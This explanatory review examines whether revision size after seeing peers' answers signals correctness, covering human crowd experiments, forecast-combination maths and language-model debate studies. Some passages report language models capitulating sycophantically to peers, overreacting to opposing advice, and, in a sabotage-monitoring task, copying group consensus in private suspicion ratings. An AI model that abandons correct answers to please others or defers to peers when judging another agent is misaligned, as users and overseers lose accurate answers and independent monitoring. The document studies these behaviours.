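# Revision size and correctness when language models see their peers' answers

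## What is revision size, and why might it show who is right?

Revision size is the distance between the answer someone gives alone and the answer they give after learning what others said. Researchers have studied such revisions in human groups since the mid-20th century, partly because people who start close to the truth often revise less than people who start far from it. If the same holds for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, then comparing the revision sizes of several models on the same question could help someone judge which to trust. This would work even when nobody knows the correct answer.

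In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) photographed a glass jar holding between 38 and 589 small plastic disks and asked three small language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, how many disks it held. In one version, each model then received the other two models' numbers and estimated again. The new estimates were more accurate, and estimates were more accurate still in a version where the models talked in a simulated chat room.

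In an invented round of the same game, the jar holds 300 disks. Each of the three agents, which can be people or models, sees the average of the other two agents' answers.

| Agent | Initial answer | Average of the other two | Second answer | Revision size | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 385 | 301 | 21 | 0.2 |
| B | 330 | 360 | 345 | 15 | 0.5 |
| C | 440 | 305 | 332 | 108 | 0.8 |

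The initial answer is what an agent says before it sees any peer's answer. C started 140 disks off and moved 108; A started 20 off and moved 21. B is the awkward case. It had a larger initial error than A but a smaller revision, only because its peers' average happened to lie close by. Dividing the revision by the gap corrects for this:

social weight = (second answer − initial answer) / (peers' answer − initial answer)

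A social weight of 0 means the agent keeps its answer, 1 means it adopts the peers' answer, and a negative value means it moves away from them. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes people's revisions in the same way, as a share of the gap to the group's mean. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measures this quantity in language models and calls it "realized weight". An agent can move without improving. B's second answer is worse than its first, although the average of all three fell from 350 to 326, closer to the truth.

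Researchers who study human groups summarise this pattern with a revision coefficient. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* uses the term for the correlation between the accuracy of people's beliefs and the size of their revisions, and reports that less accurate clinicians revised more. The argument below uses a stricter version, which correlates initial error with revision size while holding distance from peers constant. It is positive when less accurate agents revise more than their distance from their peers would explain.

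### Why anyone would want such a signal

Software developers already make language models exchange answers. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. The version in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has three steps: every model picks an answer option independently, then reads the others' choices and explanations and answers again, then does so once more. (An older proposal, also named debate, assigns two models opposite sides and has them argue before a judge. In multi-agent debate nobody has a side.)

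Such a group needs a way to decide which member to believe. In the jar experiment, Google's model on its own was more accurate than the answers the mixed groups agreed on. When the same three models rated scientific papers, Anthropic's model beat the mixed groups. As Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out, nobody could have named the strongest member in advance. Revision size is attractive because it can be calculated from two answers per agent, without an answer key.

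The same difficulty is more serious in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot directly check. A person who cannot follow a long proof or audit a large program can still ask several systems about it, show each one the others' answers, and record which ones change theirs. How useful that record is depends on why the systems change their answers.

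### Numbers, probabilities and options

When answers are numbers, revision size is the distance between the original answer and the revised one. For quantities that span a wide range, researchers often take logarithms first, so that doubling an estimate and halving it count as equally large changes.

For confidence, revision size is the change in a model's stated probability that a claim is true, such as from 0.60 to 0.75. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, asked models for a ranked list of five diagnoses with a probability for each. Dhayalkar instead computed a model's average answer from the probabilities it gave to every possible pair of digits, which removes the randomness of drawing a single reply.

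An agent either switches its multiple-choice answer or keeps it, so a revision is judged by its direction rather than its size. A revision is harmful if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and beneficial if it replaces a wrong answer with the correct one. The selectivity ratio is the rate at which an agent changes its wrong answers divided by the rate at which it changes its correct ones. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then changes 6 of its correct answers (10%) and 16 of its 40 wrong ones (40%). Its selectivity ratio is 4. If 12 of those 16 changes land on the correct option, its score rises to 66.

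Revising can still lower a model's score when the ratio is high. A model that starts with 90 correct answers and revises at the same rates changes 9 of them and only 4 of its wrong ones, so its score falls to 85 at best. Strong models have more correct answers to lose when they revise.

A language model may well change its answer when asked the same question again, even if it hasn't seen a peer's answer. This is called drift, and it matters for all three forms. An experiment that doesn't also repeat the question without showing peers' answers will wrongly attribute drift to the peers.

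### Why a reliable agent should move less

An old problem in statistics, how best to combine two estimates of one quantity, gives the reason to expect that revision size might show who is right. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits Reid and, separately, Bates and Granger with the first general method, in work from the late 1960s.

Let the agent's initial answer be x, with an error that averages zero and has variance s. Variance in this case is the average squared error, so a small s means a reliable agent. Let the peers' average be y, with an error that also averages zero, has variance t and is independent of the agent's. If the agent closes a share w of the gap, its second answer is

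x + w(y − x) = (1 − w)x + wy

and, because the errors are independent, the error variance of that answer is

V(w) = (1 − w)²s + w²t

This is a parabola in w. Its slope is −2(1 − w)s + 2wt, which is zero at

w = s / (s + t)

If the peers have t = 1, an agent with s = 1 is exactly as reliable as they are and should move 50% of the way, which cuts its error variance from 1 to 0.5. An agent with s = 9 should move 90% of the way, which cuts its variance from 9 to 0.9. Any gap between the agent and its peers consists of the agent's error and the peers' error. On average, the agent's error accounts for s/(s + t) of the gap, so an agent that moves by that fraction corrects its own expected error.

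The less reliable agent therefore moves further because it closes a larger share of the gap and usually has a larger gap to close. The typical gap is the square root of s + t, which is about 1.4 for the agent with s = 1 and 3.2 for the agent with s = 9, so their typical revisions are about 0.7 and 2.8. If neither agent knew how reliable it was and both always went halfway, their typical revisions would still be about 0.7 and 1.6. Raw revision size would track error even among agents that know nothing about their own reliability, but only because it reflects each agent's initial distance from the group, which an observer could already calculate from the initial answers. Only the share of the gap that an agent closes can add new information, so the revision coefficient has to hold distance constant.

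The formula concerns an agent's reliability, so two agents with the same s should close the same share of the gap even if one of them happens to have guessed perfectly this time. Revision size can separate agents that know a subject from agents that do not, or the questions one agent knows from those it does not, but it cannot identify a lucky guess.

Even an agent that is right can have good reason to revise its answer. If k independent peers each have error variance v, the average of their answers has error variance v/k. An agent with nine independent peers as accurate as itself should therefore move 90% of the way towards their average. Only an agent far more accurate than its peers has good reason to keep its answer when many independent peers disagree.

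The same logic applies when agents choose between options, though the arithmetic is different. Suppose that, on a question with two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time disagrees with an independent peer that is right 70% of the time. The chance that the agent is right is 0.9 × 0.3 divided by (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79%, so it should keep its answer. An agent that is right 60% of the time would have a 39% chance of being right in the same dispute, so it should switch. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models whole debates in a related way, with each agent counting its neighbours' answers as evidence and updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

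The social weight works less well for probabilities. If two agents start from even odds and each reach 0.70 from separate evidence, the correct combined probability is about 0.84, so both should revise upward. But the social weight is undefined here because their answers don't differ.

### When the peers make the same mistakes

So far the errors have been independent. Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents share, so that their agreement is weak evidence. Let c be the covariance between the agent's error and the peers' error, which is positive when they tend to miss in the same direction. The variance of the second answer gains a term, 2w(1 − w)c, and the best share becomes

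w = (s − c) / (s + t − 2c)

| Agent's variance s | Peers' variance t | Best share, c = 0 | Variance after moving | Best share, c = 0.8 | Variance after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.67 | 14% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 98% | 0.995 |

Shared mistakes shrink the best share for an agent that is more accurate than its peers' average, from 33% to 14% in the top row. An agent of equal quality should still go halfway, but doing so reduces its variance by 0.1 instead of 0.5. A much worse agent should still adopt nearly all of its peers' answer. In every row, moving helps less than it did with independent errors.

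The best share can fall below 0 or above 1. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens when the correlation between the two errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. The more accurate agent then does best by moving slightly away from its peers, because their answer contains the agent's own error plus additional error. A negative social weight can therefore be rational in principle, though it may well be a fault.

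A more serious problem for an outside observer is that errors the agents share don't affect the gaps between their answers. If three models all undercount a jar by 100 disks, they will agree closely and revise very little, so an observer who takes small revisions as a sign of accuracy will trust all three. Consistent with this concern, when groups of three copies of one model in the jar experiment talked until they agreed, their answers were no more accurate than the plain average of that model's separate estimates, while groups of three different models did gain accuracy. Copies of a model probably make the same mistakes, but the experiment varied the mix of models and did not isolate shared error as the cause.

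### What the argument needs from the agent

The argument holds only if the agent knows roughly how reliable it is, both on this question and compared with these peers. Self-knowledge is how well an agent's own signals, such as its stated confidence, separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC. When the signal is confidence, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. How much self-knowledge language models have is an empirical question.

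Rough knowledge of reliability may not be enough. Forecasters have long found that weights estimated to be optimal often do worse than a simple average. Claeskens and colleagues explain that this happens because the estimated weights are themselves noisy. When that noise is independent of the forecasts, it raises the error variance of the combined forecast by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. For an agent with s = 2 and peers with t = 1, the best share is two thirds, which leaves an error variance of 0.67. If the agent gets that share right on average but misjudges it from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.2, its error variance rises to 0.79. An agent that ignores reliability and always goes halfway does better, with an error variance of 0.75.

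The agent also has to act on what it knows, and it can fail to in two familiar ways. Sycophantic capitulation is giving up an answer because others disagree, without a reason to think it wrong. Language models are at risk of this because their developers train them partly on human approval. Stubbornness is keeping an answer despite good evidence against it. Capitulation makes accurate agents revise a lot, and stubbornness makes inaccurate agents revise little, so either can remove or reverse the link between small revisions and accuracy.

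Finally, the peers' errors must be at least partly independent of the agent's, for the reasons the table shows.

### Groups that keep averaging

An agent that revises its answer less also has more influence on the group's final answer, because its later answers retain more of its initial one. The standard model is DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In every round, each agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own estimate and its neighbours', using the same weights each time. If the network connects everyone and at least one agent gives some weight to its own view, all the estimates converge on the same weighted average of the initial answers. An agent's weight in that average is called its social power.

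Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, worked out when this process gives a group a better estimate than averaging the initial answers would. They use "susceptibility" for the social weight, the weight an agent gives to others. An agent's social power is proportional to its centrality in the network divided by its susceptibility. If all agents are equally central, halving one agent's susceptibility relative to the rest doubles its power relative to theirs. The group's final estimate is best when power is proportional to accuracy (one divided by the error variance). With equal centrality, this happens exactly when susceptibility is proportional to error variance.

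For example, if three equally central agents have error variances of 1, 2 and 3, the plain average of their initial answers has a variance of 0.67.

| Susceptibilities of the agents with variance 1, 2 and 3 | Variance of the group's final answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 (proportional to variance) | 0.55 |
| 0.44, 0.67, 0.80 (each agent's own best share) | 0.57 |
| 0.02, 0.4, 0.6 (best agent nearly immovable) | 0.86 |
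| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 (worst agent least movable) | 1.07 |

In the second row, each agent uses the share s/(s + t) that would be best for a single revision, and the group comes close to the optimum. In the third row, the most accurate agent barely moves, so the group ends up with little more than that agent's opinion and loses what the others knew. The theorem is therefore not an argument for obstinacy. In the last row, the group does worse than its best member would have done alone. Tian and colleagues also prove that if all agents are equally accurate, no pattern of influence can beat the plain average.

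Their result assumes that the initial estimates are independent and free of any common bias, but real groups can violate these assumptions. Centrality matters as much as susceptibility, so an inaccurate agent that everyone listens to can mislead a group even when its accurate members resist changing their estimates. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a related theorem by the economists Golub and Jackson, which states that DeGroot averaging in large societies reaches the truth if and only if every agent's influence approaches zero as more members join.

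In theory, agents can arrive at the right susceptibilities on their own. In *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025), each agent chooses how much weight to keep on its own opinion, aiming only to make its own final estimate as accurate as possible. When the agents take turns adjusting, they settle on weights that give everyone the best estimate the group could have produced by pooling its information directly. But an agent can only choose well if it can tell how each choice affects its accuracy, so it still needs self-knowledge.

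DeGroot averaging is a benchmark for language models, but it describes some of them poorly. Under this rule, no estimate can leave the range of the initial answers. In Pokharel and Dantu's study, models diagnosed diseases over five rounds of revision, and the probability of the correct disease repeatedly rose above every agent's starting value, most often with a Llama model from Meta. Dhayalkar found that small models sometimes moved away from a peer's position, which no set of averaging weights can reproduce.

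Tian and colleagues note that, however many rounds the group goes through, a moderator who knows what each participant saw can compute that participant's susceptibility from two successive answers. They suggest giving participants more or fewer connections depending on their susceptibility. Revision-weighted aggregation applies the same measurement more directly by combining the agents' answers and weighting each one according to how much the agent revised it.

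## Do people who revise less tend to be more accurate?

People who revise their numerical estimates less after seeing others' answers tend to have started closer to the truth. The tendency is modest, but it remains when researchers control for how far each person's first estimate was from the group's. The best evidence comes from anonymous exchanges between strangers who see only one another's numbers.

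### Networks of 40 people

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people online and paid them according to the accuracy of their estimates. Participants estimated amounts, such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar, and percentages, such as the share of people in a photograph wearing hats. They answered each question three times, with a minute for each answer.

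In each of 13 trials, the researchers put 40 people in a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of neighbours (four). Participants first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, they saw the average of their neighbours' latest answers and answered again. Eight control groups of 40 people answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers, so any change in their answers happened without social influence.

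The researchers measured errors in standard deviations of the initial answers to each question, which makes calories and candies comparable.

| | Networks, first answer | Networks, third answer | Control groups, first answer | Control groups, third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average error of individuals | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

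The error of the group's mean fell in 12 of the 13 trials. People who answered alone hardly changed, so drift cannot explain the networks' gains.

Only about 35% of people started closer to the truth than their group's mean, so most could expect to gain by moving towards it. This explains much of the individual gain, but not why the mean itself improved. If everyone in such a network closed the same share of the gap to their neighbours, the upward and downward revisions would cancel out and the mean would not change. Becker, Brackbill and Centola attribute the improvement to accurate people giving less weight to their neighbours, which made their initial answers count for more in the final mean.

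In an earlier experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let groups of 12 see one another's estimates. The estimates grew more alike, but the group's mean became no more accurate. In the doctoral thesis *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which contains a version of the 2017 paper, Becker (2018) argues that the earlier experiment was too small to detect the improvement.

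### How strong is the link?

To calculate the revision coefficient, the researchers measured three distances from each person's initial answer: to their third answer (revision size), to the truth (initial error), and to the average of their neighbours' initial answers. They fitted a straight line predicting revision size from distance to the neighbours, and kept the remainder, which is how much more or less someone revised than others who started equally far from their neighbours. They then fitted a line predicting initial error from the same distance and kept that remainder too. The revision coefficient is the correlation between the two remainders.

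Suppose a jar holds 100 candies and the neighbours' average guess is 150. One person guesses 100 and another guesses 200. Both are 50 away from the average, so if people generally moved the same fraction of the way towards others, these two would revise by the same amount. If the person at 100 moves less, something other than distance explains the difference, perhaps a better count or more confidence in it. But if the neighbours' average were 100, everyone's error would equal their distance from the average, and no statistical method could tell people who recognised their errors from people who simply moved towards the group.

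Becker reports a correlation of 0.41 between initial error and revision size, which falls to 0.25 when distance from the neighbours' estimates is held constant. Accurate people had started closer to their neighbours' estimates, so they had less far to move. These figures cover 4,340 estimates by 1,040 people, including 13 groups in a different kind of network, where everyone was connected to a single central person.

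A correlation of 0.25 means that initial error accounts for about 6% of the variation in revision size that remains after the adjustment. If the adjusted values of both followed a bell curve, then of two otherwise comparable answers, the one its author revised less would be more accurate about 58% of the time. A small revision is therefore a poor reason to trust any one person's answer, but it could still be useful when pooled over many people. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that selecting the predictions of people who resist influence improves collective accuracy, which is the idea behind a weighting method by Madirolas and de Polavieja.

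The researchers also subtracted each person's average error and average revision size before calculating the 0.25. The figure therefore measures whether the same person revises less on questions where they are closer to the truth, not whether good estimators revise less than bad ones. People showed little consistent skill in this experiment. Someone who judged the candies well was hardly more likely to judge the calories well, and the average correlation between a person's errors on different kinds of question was 0.04 for amounts and 0.03 for percentages.

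The correlation was weaker for the first revision (0.13) than for the second (0.37). By the same bell-curve calculation, the person who revised less would have the more accurate answer about 54% of the time after the first revision and 62% after the second. The size of the first revision alone was therefore a poor guide to accuracy. People also gave their neighbours' answers less weight the second time. Among those whose new answer fell between their old one and their neighbours' average, the mean social weight fell from 0.37 to 0.26. Between a sixth and a fifth of revisions fell outside that range, because people either moved away from their neighbours' average or overshot it.

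In the decentralised trials, the average revision coefficient ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. When a group had a higher coefficient on a question, its mean also tended to improve more. Across 59 group estimates, the correlation between the coefficient and the change in the mean's error was −0.71. This is partly arithmetic, because if people far from the truth revise more, for whatever reason, the mean will usually move towards the truth. The correlation confirms that the mechanism works as theorised, but it adds little evidence that people know when they are right.

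The connection between revising less and influencing the group did not hold in the centralised networks, where 39 people saw only the central person's answer. The correlation between the revision coefficient and the group's improvement was a negligible −0.16. Improvement depended on whether the central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth. When it did, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32; when it pulled the group away, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. An inaccurate central person could still help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central estimate of 120 is further from the truth than the mean, but it pulls the group in the right direction.

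### Clinicians estimating risk

*The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design with 840 practising clinicians. Each clinician watched a video of an actor describing chest pain, estimated the patient's chance of a major cardiac event within 30 days, and chose one of four treatments. According to a standard risk score, the most accurate estimate was 16%. Clinicians in the networks saw the average estimate of four anonymous contacts before giving their second and third answers.

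Initial error and revision size had a correlation of 0.66. Centola and colleagues describe a regression on initial error alone, so this figure is more fairly compared with the earlier experiment's unadjusted 0.41 than with the 0.25 that holds distance from peers constant. The question also ties error to distance. The true risk was 16%, so any error of more than 16 points was an overestimate. A clinician who answered 80% was 64 points off and, unless their contacts had made a similar mistake, also far above the contacts' average.

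*Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* describes a larger experiment by some of the same researchers, with 2,941 clinicians, seven medical cases and 84 trials. They sorted the clinicians in the networks into tenths by initial accuracy and reported that the less accurate tenths tended to make larger revisions. Their statistical test shows that this trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not measure how strong the trend is.

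This experiment also shows how much people can improve without seeing peers' answers. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the least accurate quarter of clinicians in the networks gained 16.9 points between their first and third answers. The least accurate quarter in the control groups gained 8.7 points just from considering the case again. Researchers should expect some improvement when they select people for very wrong answers, because those people have more room to improve than to get worse and some of their first answers were probably slips. About half of the apparent benefit of seeing peers' answers was therefore improvement that happens without them. A correlation between error and revision size can include the same kind of self-correction.

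The most accurate quarter of clinicians lost 3.2 points in the networks and 2.6 points in the control groups. Seeing estimates from less accurate colleagues therefore barely reduced the best clinicians' accuracy, as one would expect if they gave those estimates little weight.

### When the group does not gain

Becker's thesis also contains a second experiment, on financial forecasting, in which the improvement in the group's mean did not recur. Groups can fail to improve even when their members do, because the two kinds of error behave differently. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give the exact relation, using squared errors:

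change in average individual error = change in the group mean's error + change in the variance of answers

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 90, 110 and 130. Their mean is 110, which has a squared error of 100, while their individual squared errors average 367. After they talk, all three say 115 and both figures become 225, so the group's mean is less accurate than before but its members are more accurate on average.

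Pilgrim and Becker analysed 2,236 trials from six published experiments. Answers became more alike in 90% of the trials. In decentralised exchanges of numerical estimates, people who revised were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's mean had become less accurate.

How far the mean moves depends on who has influence. Pilgrim and Becker show that

change in the group's mean / initial spread of answers = variation in influence × correlation between influence and initial answers

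Variation in influence is the standard deviation of people's influence divided by its average. If everyone has equal influence, the variation is zero and the mean does not change. With a variation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.2, the mean moves by 0.08 standard deviations, the same size as the average improvement in the 2017 networks. Even a fairly weak tendency for more accurate people to revise less can therefore produce a gain of that size.

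People who are wrong can also revise little if they share their mistake with most of their group, like models that all undercount the objects in a jar, because they see neighbours who agree with them. Pilgrim and Becker use "calibration" for the tendency of accurate people to have more influence and "herding" for the tendency of people with average opinions to have more. When herding outweighs calibration, the group's mean becomes less accurate. Too much calibration can also do harm, by leaving the group with little more than its best member's opinion.

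Pilgrim and Becker could not estimate calibration or herding in the six datasets because they could not measure each person's influence. But they tested whether skilled people benefit less from exchanging estimates. They judged each person's skill by their accuracy on other questions, so that one lucky answer would not make someone look skilled. The most skilled quarter were also more likely to improve than to get worse, and the benefit did not vary detectably with skill.

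The spread of initial answers also matters. Estimates of amounts often have a long upper tail, because most people guess low and a few guess far too high. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, model a group whose final answer gives extra weight to one member chosen at random. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people say 80, and one says 2,000. Their mean is 272. If one member gets a third of the weight and the mean gets the rest, the result is 208 nine times out of ten, which is closer to the truth. When the extra weight falls on the person who said 2,000, the result is 848. Unequal influence usually makes this group more accurate, even though the influential member isn't chosen for accuracy, but it occasionally makes the error much larger.

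Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. As their model predicts, groups with concentrated influence had smaller errors when a long-tailed curve fitted the initial answers better than a bell curve did, while groups with more equal influence had smaller errors when the bell curve fitted better. A group's improvement after revision is therefore weak evidence that its accurate members revised less, because stubbornness unrelated to accuracy can also improve the group's answer when the initial answers are long-tailed.

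In the 2017 experiment, trials with similar revision coefficients also differed in how much the group improved. In the six decentralised trials with questions about amounts, where estimates had long tails, the average coefficient was 0.30 and the error of the mean fell by about 0.04. In the seven trials with percentage questions, the average coefficient was 0.26, but the error fell by 0.10.

### Keepers and compromisers

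A small revision is evidence that someone's initial answer was accurate, but it doesn't mean their final answer is the best one available. In estimation experiments by Bertrand Jayles and colleagues, "keepers", who stayed with their first estimate after seeing social information, started out slightly more accurate than other people. They did not improve, but "compromisers", who moved partway towards the others' estimates, did.

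A model that compromises with its peers can start out less accurate than one that keeps its answer, yet finish more accurate. If the peers' average has an error variance of 1, a model that also has an error variance of 1 and keeps its answer stays at 1. By the formula for combining two independent estimates, a model that starts at 1.5 does best by moving 60% of the way to the peers' average, which reduces its variance to 0.6. Which model an observer should favour therefore depends on whether they want the best initial answer or the best final one.

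### Yes-or-no questions

Becker expected accurate people to revise less because confidence tends to go with accuracy, and the thesis cites the psychologist Asher Koriat for this. But Koriat also found that on questions with two possible answers, people are more confident when they choose the more popular answer, whether or not it is correct, so the link reverses when most people are wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people answer by drawing on a few considerations from a stock that they largely share with others. If nearly all of those considerations favor the same answer, the person feels sure, and other people are likely to reach that answer too.

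Rome lies further north than New York, but New York's cold winters come easily to mind and suggest the opposite. If 70% of a group say New York is further north, they will probably be more confident than the 30% who say Rome. Seeing the group's answers then gives the majority another reason to keep theirs, while those who said Rome see that most people disagree with them. On questions like this, people who keep their answer are more often wrong, and revisions are more often harmful than beneficial.

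Numerical questions offer some protection against this. Wrong estimates can fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel, and a person can move a little without giving up their answer. With two options, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, and any revision is a complete switch. Both clinician experiments let participants see their contacts' risk estimates but not their choice of treatment, so the results do not show what happens when people see how many others chose each option. Becker's thesis lists the effect of social influence on yes-or-no beliefs as an unexplored subject.

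Other writers are more wary of letting groups revise. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* considers groups that repeatedly share and update opinions about objective facts, and advises caution in using such methods for important decisions. In *Solving problems in social groups*, a letter commenting on the 2017 experiment, Bruggeman (2017) contrasts the experiment with the danger of groupthink, in which social influence makes people converge on one inaccurate idea.

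Evidence that small revisions go with accurate estimates may also not carry over to solving problems, such as writing proofs, plans or designs. Becker's thesis explains that two inaccurate estimates can average out to an accurate one, but two poor solutions do not necessarily combine into a good one. For example, if a jar holds 300 candies, guesses of 250 and 350 average to the correct count, but two engineers whose bridge designs fail for different reasons cannot make a sound bridge by averaging their drawings.

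Some groups also don't exchange answers anonymously. Becker's thesis cites Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, in which people gave an obviously false answer after everyone else in the room had given it. When Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955, people conformed less if they answered anonymously. Face to face, people may revise to avoid standing out, even when they still believe their first answer. When they do, revision size partly measures their wish to fit in.

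### Forecasters who update over time

Forecasters often revise in response to news, whether or not they have seen anyone else's forecast. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year tournament in which people gave probabilities for almost 500 geopolitical questions and could update them as events unfolded. The most accurate forecasters made small, frequent updates, while less skilled forecasters tended to reaffirm their initial judgement or make rare, large changes.

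In the tournament too, then, forecasters who made small changes tended to be more accurate, but those who refused to change did not. Becker, Brackbill and Centola measured the change from the first answer to the last, whereas Atanasov and colleagues measured the size of each update. Ten updates of three percentage points can move a forecast as far as one update of 30, so a forecaster who follows events closely may move a long way in total while making only small updates.

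Forecasters who revised in small steps were more accurate largely because their initial forecasts were better. Someone who starts with a sensible probability rarely needs a large correction, but still has to respond when circumstances change. If a forecaster reports the same probability for months despite relevant news, an observer cannot tell whether the forecaster judged the news unimportant or stopped paying attention.

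## How far do language models move when the answer is a number or a probability?

Nobody appears to have published a revision coefficient for language models. At least two research groups have collected the data needed to calculate one, which are models' answers before and after seeing their peers' views, but they report the answers' accuracy rather than whether the less accurate models moved more. Other researchers measure how far models move on questions that have no correct answer. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model advice from an invented adviser.

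### Accuracy before and after an exchange

In the jar experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues collected 504 pairs of individual estimates from before and after a chat-room discussion. A typical first estimate was wrong by a factor of about 3.0, and a typical second estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Some of that gain might have occurred without the discussion, because the models saw the photograph again before their second estimate and no control group looked twice without hearing from peers.

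In another task from the same study, three models rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour looked, tried to reach a consensus through discussion, and then rated it again in private. The prompt allowed any rating, but in the cases that involved sabotage, 417 of 447 private ratings matched the agreed one exactly. If a model adopts the group's answer whether it started close to the truth or far from it, its revisions don't indicate how reliable it is.

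In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave probabilities for 202 yes-or-no events, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. When all three had the same background information, their median forecast improved by about 4% on a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. That is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.61 to 0.62. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

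Their data are public, so anyone could calculate a revision coefficient from them, but it would probably understate the link between revision size and correctness. A forecaster who gives 0.70 to events that happen 70% of the time is as reliable as possible, yet its error is 0.30 when the event happens and 0.70 when it does not. That difference is due to chance, so revision size cannot track it. Questions about jar contents or calories would be a better test because their answers do not depend on chance.

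### An adviser of stated reliability

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how models change their confidence when told how reliable an adviser is. Most of the work used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities and got about three quarters of them right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the scores it gave the two answer letters, then rescaled that confidence to match its success rate more closely. The resulting confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88.

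The researchers then gave Gemma a second prompt describing a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They made this adviser's answer agree with Gemma's, oppose it, or appear as a blank. They also either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it is given, so replacing the answer removed all trace of it, which no experiment on people can do.

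Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with its answer hidden and 39.2% of the time with it visible. It never switched when its answer was visible and there was no opposing advice. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 0.21, although the answer contained no new information.

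Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was merely copying the answer in the prompt. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was rechecking the question, though it kept about a quarter of the wrong ones. In another version, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. Gemma then no longer tended to keep the visible answer, switching 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Gemma was evidently favouring its own answer rather than any answer in the prompt.

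The opposite bias concerns disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

which is a drop of 17 percentage points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's average response to opposing advice was 2.58 times the ideal one. In this example, that would be a drop of 43 points, to 37%, and the model would switch when it should have kept its answer. If the adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen to 90%. Gemma's response to supporting advice was close to ideal, at about 1.1 times the correct size.

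An ideal observer switches only if its confidence in its initial answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma's initial answer was hidden from it, Gemma usually kept that answer only if its confidence was far above the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to justify keeping the answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
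| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, yet it usually changed Gemma's answer unless Gemma was more than 77% confident. With a 70% accurate adviser, the threshold rose to about 96%. Gemma nearly always switched when its confidence was below the threshold and rarely did when it was above, so a switch shows little more than which side of the threshold Gemma was on. With the 70% adviser, Gemma would switch about as often at 60% confidence as at 90%, even though its own confidence scores differed.

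The two biases recur in other models, to different degrees.

| Model | Switches when opposed, answer hidden | Switches when opposed, answer visible | Response to opposing advice, relative to ideal | Response to supporting advice, relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
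| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

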